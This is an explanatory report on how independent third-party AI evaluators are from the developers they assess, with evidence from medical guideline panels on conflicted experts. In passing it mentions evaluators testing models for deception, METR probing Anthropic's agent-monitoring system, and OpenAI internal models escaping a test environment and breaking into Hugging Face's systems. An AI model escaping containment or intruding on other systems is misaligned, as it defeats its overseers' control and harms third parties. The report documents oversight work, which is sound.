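# Keeping Third-Party AI Evaluators Independent of the Companies They Assess

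## Who evaluates AI developers, and how the evaluators depend on them

A third-party AI evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or assesses its safety practices. Most of this work concerns frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Evaluators look for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and for signs that a model might act against its developer's wishes. They also check whether the developer's safeguards work. Governments, customers and the public rely on the results because they cannot inspect the models themselves and a company assessing its own product has a reason to report favourable results.

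The developer holds the models, the internal records and often the money. It also employs, or would like to employ, many of the people skilled enough to evaluate it. Several kinds of safeguard are meant to make findings trustworthy despite this dependence: limits on who may vote, disclosure, rules on shares and jobs, separation of payment from selection, contract terms, and licensing with inspection. Medicine, drug standards and financial auditing have used most of these for decades, with mixed results.

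### The organisations

Four evaluators come up repeatedly. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive the people overseeing them. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, builds tools for understanding AI systems and investigates incidents. SecureBio tests whether models could help with dangerous biology, and has tested several of them before their release.

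Evaluators fund themselves in different ways. METR relies mainly on donations, has taken no funding from AI companies, and refuses gifts made by or at the direction of frontier developers' employees. It does use large amounts of free tokens (the units in which developers measure and bill model use) from those companies. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that evaluators deserve fair pay, so Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value. SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment, takes no money for other assessments, and states in its public reports which arrangement applied.

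Commercial evaluators such as Vals AI and Artificial Analysis also run models through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and publish the scores. Government bodies that test models include the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST, and the European Commission's AI Office. A developer cannot cut a government institute's budget, but the institutes still need developers to give them access. They also have ties to the private evaluators. AISI is one of METR's funders, and METR has a small contract with the AI Office. Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of CAISI, is now head of governance at Transluce.

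The AI Evaluator Forum brings together many of these organisations and writes standards for them. Transluce founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the notice for the public launch in San Diego, lists speakers from METR, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, and announces a new standard for independent evaluations. That standard, AEF-1, is dated December 2025 and sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and also adopted it, so the evaluators are partly making their own rules. The developers have a separate industry body with a similar name, the Frontier Model Forum.

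### Testing a model, auditing a company, setting a standard

Testing a model means giving it tasks and scoring what it does. Outsiders have mostly done this through an API, which lets them send requests to a model without seeing the systems around it. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways developers use outside assessors. An assessor may confirm the developer's own tests by repeating or reviewing them, may apply its own methods, or may supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. The third use is close to ordinary contracting and can conflict with the first, because an organisation that helps design a developer's tests and later confirms them is checking its own work.

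*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation, because a model can do harm inside the company before anyone outside has used it. It also sets out four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much an audit can establish. At the lowest level, which the paper regards as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, so even a scrupulous auditor today takes a good deal on trust. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the paper judges the top two levels not yet feasible.

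A standard-setting body writes the rules or test methods that others apply. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* points out that developing an evaluation and conducting one sometimes blur together. The distinction still matters, because a conflict of interest in standard-setting can affect every evaluation that uses the standard. If one tester skews a report, a second tester can repeat the work and get a different answer. But suppose a standard allows ten attempts per task when checking whether a model can help with a weapon, and a determined misuser would make a thousand. Ten honest evaluators who follow the standard may then produce ten reassuring reports. Their agreement would normally count as evidence, but here it only reflects the rule they share.

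*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a paper on how evaluators, developers and funders influence one another, describes capital flowing towards models that score well, which gives developers a commercial interest in how benchmarks are built. The paper also lists contingent pay and recusal (removing people with conflicts of interest from a piece of work) among the subjects that third-party evaluators have tried to regulate for themselves.

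Several bodies are now writing the early rules for AI evaluation. According to NIST (2026), CAISI has drafted best practices for automated benchmark evaluations, drawing on measurement work "in close concert with industry". An international network of government institutes has finished its first best-practice guidance, which AISI (2026) describes as support for third-party evaluators. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the London security think tank RUSI, proposes shared rules for giving outsiders access. The paper discloses that Google supported the project and states that its views are not necessarily Google's. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that Google changed the text, but readers can't check, and anyone who adopts the framework faces the same uncertainty. There is a technical reason to cooperate with developers, who know their systems best, and this makes it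 hard to exclude them from standard-setting.

### What the system cards show about funding

When a frontier developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing the tests and their results. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping study, listed every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and traced each one to the organisation that carried it out and then to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it found, 68% were internal, meaning the developer had tested its own model. Outside organisations carried out the other 166 or so, an average of about two per card out of roughly seven.

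Few outside organizations evaluate AI developers, and the same ones recur from one developer to the next. In some cases, developers fund the evaluators who help to evaluate them. The other evaluators get their money from the same few philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The study found that funding was significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce, even allowing for the clustering expected with so few funders and evaluators.

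Funding may be concentrated simply because few donors understand a young and specialised field, so concentration alone does not prove that funders exert pressure. It does make the field fragile, since many evaluators could be affected at once if two or three foundations changed their minds. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the task. An evaluator who loses a foundation's grant may be left with a developer as the only source of money.

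The map's main limit is that it shows only what evaluators and funders disclose. An undisclosed payment from a developer would make an evaluator look more independent than it is, so the developer-funded part is best read as a minimum. The map can also miss outside work, because a system card contains only what the developer chose to cite. A separate study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 release reports by developers and 248 third-party sources on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. It found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. Outsiders produce a good deal of evaluation that developers need not mention in system cards. Much of it uses public products, which outsiders can test without the developer's invitation. Third-party work is probably scarce in system cards partly because the work cited there depends on such an invitation.

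### Conflict of interest and independence

A conflict of interest is a past, present or expected interest that creates a significant risk of improperly influencing someone's judgement in carrying out a duty. Because the definition requires only a significant risk, an evaluator who owns shares in a developer has a conflict from the day she starts assessing it, whatever she writes. A colleague who owns no shares but hopes the developer will hire him next year also has a conflict, since the definition covers expected interests.

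An evaluator is independent in fact if its ties to the developer do not alter its findings, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew about all those ties would still trust the findings. An evaluator who owns shares in the developer may well be independent in fact but will probably fail the test of appearance. A consultant who hides a payment he received from the developer also fails that test, even if everybody currently trusts him, because the outsider in the test would know about the payment.

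METR applies a version of this test to its own staff, asking them to imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict, along with what the conflicted person contributed, and to consider whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust the assessment materially less. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes the test and applies it to the whole field. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities set up evaluators, and that staff move among all three. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". This is a strong point about appearances, and passing a donation through a charity does not obviously remove the problem. But it is not evidence about whether evaluators are independent in fact, because Bak-Coleman traces connections without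 identifying any case where a connection changed an evaluator's findings.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluators as those able to exercise their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. They must also have the practical means to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep working. By this standard, an evaluator with no conflicts of interest can still lack independence if it cannot repeat its own experiment.

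A conflict of interest differs from actual bias, which is a skew in the judgement itself and can exist without any financial interest. Someone convinced that AI is mostly hype, or that catastrophe is near, may misread a result with nothing to gain from it. Incompetence is a separate problem, but in this field it is easy to mistake for favouritism. A test for a dangerous ability shows what the tester managed to get the model to do, so a tester who gives up early will report less danger. Outsiders can't distinguish that report from one a developer paid to make favourable, and a declaration of interests does nothing to prevent careless testing.

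Regulatory capture occurs when a body meant to oversee an industry comes to serve it. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo worries about auditors who get a desk and a badge, join the staff for Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rules about shareholdings would not prevent this kind of capture, because it can happen without any individual having a financial stake.

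### Four channels of dependence

Developers can influence evaluators through people, money, access, and the power to end the relationship.

| Channel | What creates the dependence | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | Evaluators have worked for the developer, or may want to | A developer offers an evaluator a job while the evaluation is still running |
| Money | The developer pays for the assessment or supports the evaluator | SecureBio asks some of the firms it assesses to cover the costs |
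| Access | The developer controls the models, records and staff that the evaluator needs | METR uses free tokens from companies whose models it evaluates |
| Power to end the relationship | The developer can decline to work with the evaluator again | After a harsh report, a developer picks someone else to test its next model |

Several of these channels usually operate at once. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a man leaves the AI company he founded with his sister and starts an evaluator. While he is assessing her company, she offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity. She makes no threat and asks for no particular finding, but he fears he will lose both the job and any future evaluations unless his report is glowing, so he writes a favourable one. The case is exaggerated, but the mechanism is ordinary.

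An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still depend on them for other resources. METR takes no cash from developers, but free tokens have a cash value and a developer can stop supplying them. For that reason, Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls for the funded period, but a provider's credits as only partly under its control. They coded twelve African evaluation projects and the roles of ten government institutes in three joint testing exercises, and found that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the infrastructure never reached more than partial independence. In one exercise, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Part of the result follows from the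 definitions, because the framework includes secure infrastructure in its meaning of independence, and most of the cases concern scarce resources in Africa, not a developer putting pressure on its assessor. The study still identifies a form of dependence that would not appear in a list of payments.

The power to end the relationship is the hardest of the four for outsiders to see. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. If a developer quietly fails to renew such a contract, outsiders cannot tell whether it is retaliating or has changed its schedule. The evaluator may not be able to tell either, and that uncertainty is perhaps enough to make it cautious.

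### From informal pilots to embedded evaluators

In a 2024 statement, the evaluator METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It called those engagements informal pilots or research collaborations. All of the work was done under non-disclosure agreements, and METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that the findings would inform a decision to release. Access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center, the organisation in which METR began, but the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task) and never had the version that OpenAI released. That version had improvements, such as a longer working memory for text, that were relevant to the limits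 the testers had observed.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first embedded assessment, in which an outside evaluator gets access inside the developer close to that of an employee. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and the research organisation Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They spent six days on site, but they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The March result is some evidence that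 an evaluator dependent on a developer for access can still deliver unwelcome news, though it is hard to generalise from two short engagements that both had the developer's consent.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the pace of AI development and proposed using embedded evaluators to verify the slowdown. He said Anthropic would adopt them whatever its rivals did. OpenAI's Sam Altman committed to employee-like access soon afterwards, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support. Within a week, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its more than one hundred signatories asked that embedded evaluators be free of developer ownership, other significant business with developers, and pay that depends on the findings. Several signatories run organisations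 that might provide embedded evaluators, so they have relevant expertise but also stand to benefit from demand for the work.

On September 29, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes policymakers increasingly turning to evaluators, who audit systems "on behalf of the companies that create them". Politicians and companies were making plans that relied on auditors two years after METR had declined to call itself one.

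### The shortage of unconnected experts

The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because auditors cannot examine a job that none of them understands. Much of that expertise exists only inside the companies that build frontier models. Those companies are also the natural next employers for evaluators who become good at finding faults in the companies' work.

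The careers of some evaluators show the overlap. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce and co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Bak-Coleman sees such careers as a revolving door. He writes that many of the Forum's member organisations employ people who used to work for AI companies, for charities in the effective altruism movement (which tries to direct money to where it does the most good), or for other groups the movement funds. He groups former developer staff with former charity staff and gives no figure for either, so his account does not show how many evaluators used to work for the companies they assess.

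The same careers may also make evaluators better at their work. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none, since the auditor can get nothing done. A former employee knows which documents to ask for and which engineer to question. Keeping that person off the team would make the assessment look more independent, but it might also mean that nobody asks for the right log. METR faced a related hiring problem in 2024, when it listed hiring among the factors that would decide whether it could take on formal evaluations at all. It needed people good enough for the work, without pulling them away from the research that made the work possible.

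## Medical guideline panels: do conflicted experts change the recommendations?

Medicine has had a shortage of experts without industry ties for decades, and researchers have measured some of the consequences. A clinical practice guideline is a set of recommendations, written by a panel of experts, on how to diagnose or treat a condition. The panel chooses which questions to answer, reads a systematic review of the evidence (a search for every relevant study, with an assessment of each one's reliability), and weighs a treatment's benefits against its harms. Members then often vote on whether to recommend the treatment and how strongly.

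Medical guideline panels resemble a group writing standards for AI evaluation in that they are small and companies with a stake in the outcome pay many of their members. Campsall, Colizza and colleagues (2016), in *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines and the Biomedical Industry*, examined 290 guidelines from 2012 and found a median of 13 members per panel. Where guidelines reported members' finances, 38% of members had a financial relationship with a drug or device company. Murayama (2023), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest Among the Authors of the Clinical Practice Guidelines*, traced drug-company payments to all 27 people who wrote Japan's 2020 guideline on rheumatoid arthritis, with a median of about $100,000 each over five years. People outside the panels also act on their recommendations. Spithoff, Leece and colleagues (2020), in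 *Drivers of the opioid crisis*, cite research showing that American doctors prescribed fewer opioids after a 2016 government guideline.

The argument for keeping conflicted experts off a panel, or away from its votes, depends on three claims. The first is that panels with conflicted members favour the sponsor's product more often than other panels do. The second is that the money causes at least part of this difference, and companies hiring experts who already agree with them doesn't explain all of it. The third is that removing or outvoting the conflicted members changes the result.

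The remedy depends on whether payments change experts' opinions. If a company only pays experts who already like its drug, one who gives up the money will still vote the same way, and barring her removes an honest opinion from the panel.

### Do conflicted panels favour the product?

In 2011 hardly anyone had studied whether conflicts of interest change guideline recommendations. Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2011), in *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, searched medical publications from 1980 onwards and found twelve relevant studies. Depending on the study, between 56% and 87% of guideline authors had at least one conflict. But no study compared the recommendations of conflicted and unconflicted authors. The only evidence about recommendations came from case studies of authors who seemed to favor companies they had ties to, and researchers tend to write up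 the cases that look suspicious. In one survey, 7% of authors believed that their own industry ties had influenced their conclusions, while 19% believed that such ties had influenced their colleagues. People are probably bad at noticing this influence in themselves, though both figures could be accurate if many respondents had the same few colleagues in mind.

Two years later, much the same team tested the link directly in *Conflicts of Interest among Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Glycemic Control* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2013). They checked whether 13 guidelines on type 2 diabetes were more likely to recommend a drug when more of their authors had ties to its manufacturer. On average, 44% of a guideline's authors had a financial conflict, and the share ranged from none to 94%. The team found no significant relationship between those ties and the drugs recommended.

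Thirteen guidelines is a small sample, though. A drug also counted as recommended if the guideline considered it suitable for any group of patients, even with heavy restrictions, so a panel that moved its sponsor's drug from last resort to first choice would have looked the same as one that did not. American guidelines were much more likely to recommend a given drug, and the two most conflicted panels were American, so it is hard to separate the effect of financial conflicts from differences between countries.

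*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) is the largest attempt to combine the evidence. It covers 21 studies of guidelines and three other kinds of document. For each kind, it reports a relative risk, the share of conflicted documents that favoured the product divided by the share of unconflicted documents that did. A relative risk of 1 means no difference. The 95% interval gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

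| Type of document | Documents | Relative risk | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Reports of drug and device advisory committees | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces, such as editorials | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four combined | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

Conflicted guideline panels favour the product an estimated 26% more often, which is about one extra favourable recommendation in every nine guidelines. But 86 guidelines are too few to settle the matter. The interval runs from 7% less often to 69% more often, so the guideline data alone cannot rule out that conflicts make no difference. They also don't show that conflicts are harmless, since they fit a 50% increase slightly better than they fit no difference.

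The interval for the combined figure excludes 1, but the team decided to calculate that figure after planning the main analysis, and combining the results assumes that guideline panels behave roughly like editorial writers. The most precise estimate comes from US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees, where outside experts vote on whether a drug or device should be approved. Across 17,816 individual votes, members with financial conflicts voted in favour 14% more often, with an interval of 7% to 21%.

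All of this evidence is observational. Fifteen of the 21 studies compared documents that differed in more than their conflicts, such as in the drugs they covered. A good new drug may attract both more company-funded researchers and more recommendations, which would make the two correlate even if funding had changed nobody's judgement. On the other hand, eleven studies relied entirely on authors' own disclosures, so some of the "unconflicted" documents probably had conflicted authors, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

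Lima, Mirza and Guyatt (2023), in *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, still relied on the 2020 estimate for guidelines and concluded that the extent of the influence "remains uncertain". That is fair for guidelines taken alone, but the results for all four kinds of document are in the same direction and the voting data are fairly precise, so conflicted panels probably favour the product somewhat more often. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, a version of the same review with a summary for general readers, advises doctors and patients to rely mainly on documents whose authors have no financial conflicts. This is a sensible precaution when an equally good unconflicted guideline exists, but sometimes there isn't one.

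The review also found one study of a conflict that came from panel members' profession rather than from a company. The study covered twelve guidelines on breast cancer screening, and panels that included a radiologist were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening (relative risk 2.10, interval 0.92 to 4.77). Twelve guidelines are too few to prove much, but AI evaluators earn their living from evaluation, much as radiologists often do from screening. A standards group made up of evaluators might ask for more testing than is useful, even if no member had taken money from a developer.

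### Does the money cause the difference?

The best evidence comes from FDA advisory committees, which record each member's vote, though they are not guideline panels. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analyses 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial tie was to the company seeking approval had odds of voting for it about 1.5 times those of members with no ties. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not clearly differ from those with no ties (odds ratio 1.16). Members who sat on an advisory board only for the company seeking approval had odds about five times those of members with no ties.

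Members with money from one company were more favourable than members with money from several (1.5 against 1.16). This suggests some loyalty to a particular firm, because if payments were only a sign of general enthusiasm for new drugs, members paid by several companies should be at least as favourable. But the gap is small compared with the uncertainty in each figure, and chance could easily have produced it. The advisory-board result is much larger, but it is also the easiest to explain without any influence, because a company will naturally choose advisers who already believe in its drug.

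Companies probably both select experts and influence them. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, a critique of how one medical society wrote its guideline on Lyme disease, quotes a textbook on drug marketing. The textbook advises companies to identify influential doctors who can run trials, publish on the disease and "help draft treatment guidelines". A company that follows this advice chooses its experts and then works with them for years, so even a perfect record of payments would not show whether the choice of experts or the later work with them had affected a vote.

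To tell whether payment changes experts' opinions or companies hire experts who already agree with them, somebody would need to know how the same experts voted before and after a company began paying them. Nejstgaard and colleagues recommend comparing guidelines that answer the same question by similar methods. This would address the problem that guidelines cover different drugs, but it would not separate the two explanations. It is plausible that money changes votes, but the medical evidence does not establish that it does.

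An organiser choosing a panel may not need to know whether company payments change experts' views or go to experts who already hold favourable ones. Suppose a third of the specialists in a field favour a product, companies pay mostly those specialists, and the organiser recruits from the same well-known experts that companies like to hire. The panel will then be more favourable than the field as a whole, even if every member is sincere. Looking for members who disagree or limiting the number of paid members would help, but asking paid members to return the money would not.

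### Does removing or outvoting them change the result?

A 2006 JAMA paper on 221 FDA meetings held between 2001 and 2004 found that each additional person with a conflict was associated with a 10% greater likelihood that a meeting would favour the drug, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in drug regulation. Excluding the conflicted votes would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at most meetings, but would not have changed which side won at any meeting.

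This is the most direct evidence against the third claim, but a recount removes only a person's vote, not any influence they had in the discussion beforehand. The evidence also comes from committees that mostly had clear majorities. In a close vote, even a minority of conflicted members can matter a good deal. If five conflicted members of a 13-person panel all vote for a product, it needs only two of the other eight votes to win. If only those eight may vote, it needs five.

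A Japanese panel writing a guideline on gout and high uric acid tried something closer to an experiment, described in *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members with and without Financial Conflict* (Hisatome, Hamada and colleagues, 2023). Members who had received between 500,000 and 5 million yen from companies could discuss a recommendation but not vote on it. This rule applied to eight of the 26 members for three questions about drugs that lower uric acid. Those eight cast test votes that did not count.

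Seventeen of the 18 eligible voters conditionally favoured giving the drugs to patients with kidney disease, as did seven of the eight barred members. Both groups opposed giving them to patients with high blood pressure or heart failure. Four of the eight barred members rejected the drugs outright for heart failure, compared with two of the 18 eligible voters.

So the rule made no difference to these three recommendations. But the barred members knew that someone would analyse their votes, and Hisatome and colleagues suggest that they may have been strict to avoid suspicion. The barred members had also taken part in the discussion, so the two groups may have agreed partly because the eight had already persuaded the 18. A better test would collect votes both before and after the discussion.

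Removing conflicted members may also make decisions worse. Policy and Medicine's *Report Finds “Conflicts of Interest” Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee Votes* (2015) describes a study by James Cooper and Joseph Golec, who compared committee decisions with objective criteria. Recommendations in favour of a drug were more likely to match the criteria when the committee had conflicted members. If that is right, some of the extra favourable votes in other studies may reflect better knowledge of the drug, though the finding depends heavily on the choice of criteria.

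Nobody has properly tested whether keeping conflicted members in a minority helps. Nejstgaard and colleagues found no difference between documents with at least half conflicted authors and documents with fewer, but they call the analysis simplistic and had little data. None of the studies they reviewed reported enough to show whether a conflicted chair has more influence than a conflicted ordinary member. They mention that the FDA tightened its rules in 2008, and that the one study covering only later meetings found a weaker association than the others. The stricter rules may be the cause, but this is a single comparison.

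### Stacked panels

An organiser can also shape the result without breaking any rule about money by leaving out people likely to object, a practice called panel stacking. Spithoff and colleagues looked for it in 13 guidelines, published from 2009 to 2012, on prescribing opioids for long-term pain not caused by cancer. They used a checklist of seven warning signs, including a chair with industry funding and a lack of outside review, and found 43 instances, or just over three per guideline.

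Stacking was the hardest sign to detect because the researchers could not know what each member had believed beforehand, so they looked at members' expertise instead. To pass their test, a panel needed at least 10% pain specialists and at least 10% addiction specialists, a mix that would probably include people who had seen the benefits of opioids and people who had seen the harm. About half of the guidelines failed (the paper lists six in its text but seven in its table), and the six in the text had too few addiction specialists.

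The study does not show that organisers deliberately excluded addiction specialists, and it did not measure whether the lopsided panels recommended opioids more freely. But it identifies a problem that a limit on conflicted members would not fix. A panel of only pain doctors with no industry money could satisfy every financial rule and still include nobody who regularly treats addiction.

General quality ratings also missed the problem. The guideline that scored highest in an earlier review had five of the seven warning signs. A financial conflict did not lower the score as long as the panel reported it and described its possible effect.

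### Rules on who may chair, discuss and vote

Medical organisations have mostly settled on a few rules for conflicted experts. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine (now the National Academy of Medicine) advised panels to choose a chair with no conflicts and to avoid conflicted members where possible. If a panel cannot do its work without them, they should be a minority. The Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline writers, also wants an unconflicted chair. It lets conflicted experts join the discussion but keeps anyone with a direct financial conflict out of the decision on what to recommend and how strongly. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write heart guidelines together, require that the chair and most members have no relevant industry relationships. The other members may not draft or vote on recommendations that their relationships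 affect.

These rules limit different kinds of power. A chair decides what the panel discusses and for how long, and often when it has reached agreement. A majority rule makes it harder for conflicted members to carry a vote by themselves. Letting conflicted members speak but not vote keeps their knowledge available, but does little to stop them from persuading others. If they are the only ones who understand a technical question, the other members may vote as they advise.

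Organisations apply these principles differently. *World Allergy Organization (WAO) Diagnosis and Rationale for Action against Cow's Milk Allergy* describes a panel on which most members had no conflicts of interest. An independent, anonymous committee judged the conflicts. One of the panel's two co-chairs had none. The other abstained from part of the process because they knew which companies gave the WAO educational grants.

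*Diagnosis and Management of Infectious Encephalitis in Adults*, a European guideline approved in November 2025, also followed the Guidelines International Network. Members heard about each other's conflicts before a discussion, and the organisers saw no need to stop anyone voting, but they did prevent members from assessing the quality of their own studies. *Esophageal cancer practice guidelines 2022 edited by the Japan esophageal society* goes further and bars study authors from voting, along with anyone with ties to the manufacturer or a competitor. An AI standards group could apply either rule to people who built a benchmark it is considering.

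The American College of Chest Physicians tried a more ambitious arrangement in its 2012 guideline on drugs that prevent blood clots. It gave the main responsibility for each chapter to a methodologist (a specialist in judging evidence, who need not be an expert in the disease) without conflicts. Experts with important financial or intellectual conflicts contributed their knowledge but were not supposed to make the final decision. Spithoff and colleagues cite research suggesting that evidence reviews are less accurate when subject experts lead them, which is a reason to use this arrangement even when nobody has a conflict. Seven of the 13 opioid guidelines they examined had no methodologist in a leading role.

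### What happens to the rules in practice

Campsall and colleagues asked guideline organisations about their policies and compared the answers with the guidelines they had published. Of the 60 organisations that described their procedures, 41 said most panel members must be free of conflicts. Twenty-five of those 41 had published at least one guideline in 2012 for which most panel members disclosed financial relationships with drug or device companies.

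This may overstate the number of real breaches. The survey ran from late 2013 to early 2014, so some organisations may have adopted the rule after publishing the guideline. Others may count only relationships relevant to the topic, as the AHA/ACC does, while the study counted any disclosed relationship with such a company. The study could also have missed breaches, since members do not always declare their ties. But overcounting is unlikely to explain all 25 apparent breaches out of 41, and only 15 of the 60 organisations had a procedure for dealing with violations.

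The study also found that organisations with more safeguards made fewer recommendations for patented products. Each extra procedure from a list of 18 was associated with 9% fewer positive recommendations and 32% more negative ones. There was no such pattern for drugs and devices in general. This is roughly what one would expect if the safeguards worked, since companies care most about products still under patent. But many organisations apparently did not follow their written policies, so it is odd that the policies would have this effect. Perhaps organisations that are already wary of industry both write longer policies and recommend fewer new products.

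A smaller study shows why the rules are hard to follow. *Managing Conflicts of Interest in the UK National Institute for Health and Care Excellence* (Graham, Alderson and Stokes, 2015) reports interviews with 14 senior staff and panel chairs who worked on guidelines for NICE, which writes them for England's health service. Under the rules at the time, a chair had to give up any personal financial interest. A member who had received money within the past year from the maker of a product under discussion had to declare it and leave. A member whose money came from the same industry but was unconnected to the product could normally stay. The chair decided how to handle non-financial interests, such as a strong opinion on the treatment that a member had expressed publicly.

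The people interviewed approved of the policy but found it awkward to apply. They had to trust what members declared, and one staff member said that most forms came back marked "none", although very few clinical experts had nothing to declare. Recruitment was also hard, particularly for chairs, because "the people who know the most about it have the most conflicts". One solution was to appoint a conflicted applicant as an ordinary member rather than as chair, since it is easier to send a member out of the room.

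Sending conflicted members out also caused problems. Treatments for a condition form a sequence, and a member might have a conflict about one step but not the next. On one panel, the chair wanted to hear from only two experts on a question, and both had to leave. Some organisers got round this by arranging the agenda so that conflicted members could skip a session. Two of the study's three authors had worked on NICE guidelines, and everyone they interviewed helped to run the system, so the generally positive view of the policy is not surprising and the complaints are probably more informative. The study did not examine whether the exclusions changed any recommendations.

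### Applying the evidence to AI panels

The medical evidence moderately supports having an unconflicted chair and barring conflicted members from voting. These rules would probably have a small effect, but panels would lose little expertise, because a developer's engineer could still explain how a test works and where it might fail. The evidence for excluding conflicted experts from the discussion altogether is weaker, and the loss of expertise would be greater in AI because there are few experts outside the developers.

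Some differences between medicine and AI suggest that conflicts could matter more in AI. A guideline panel usually has published trials that limit what it can reasonably recommend. An AI panel deciding how many attempts a tester should make, or how dangerous a score must be to count as a warning, often has little evidence to guide it. In the 2020 review, the highest estimate was for opinion pieces, where authors have the most freedom, although it was also the least precise. Conflicts in medicine are mostly consulting fees, speaking fees and research grants. In the studies that Norris and colleagues reviewed in 2011, at most 17% of guideline authors owned shares in a company. A former employee of a frontier developer may hold shares worth far more than a doctor's lecture fees, and the medical studies provide little evidence about interests of that size.

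Ties to competing companies do not reliably cancel out. An expert paid by several drug companies may have no reason to prefer one company's drug, and someone who consults for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may likewise be fair when comparing their models. But an AI standard usually applies to every developer. If a weaker test would save them all money, an expert who works for three developers has more reason to prefer it than an expert who works for one.

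Adding members from outside the industry would make a panel harder to stack, provided someone also checks their ties. The FDA has paid less attention to conflicts among the patient and consumer representatives on its committees than among the scientists, even though drug companies fund some of the groups those representatives belong to (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026, *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*). A public-interest group on an AI panel might likewise depend on a donor with a large stake in a developer.

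The methodologist's role is harder to copy for AI evaluation. Medicine has methodologists who can judge a clinical trial without specializing in the disease, and they broadly agree on how to do it. Statisticians and measurement researchers could do part of this job for AI, and they could certainly chair a panel. But nobody has yet settled how to tell whether a model can't do a task or the tester didn't try hard enough to get it to, and the people working on that question often have ties to developers.

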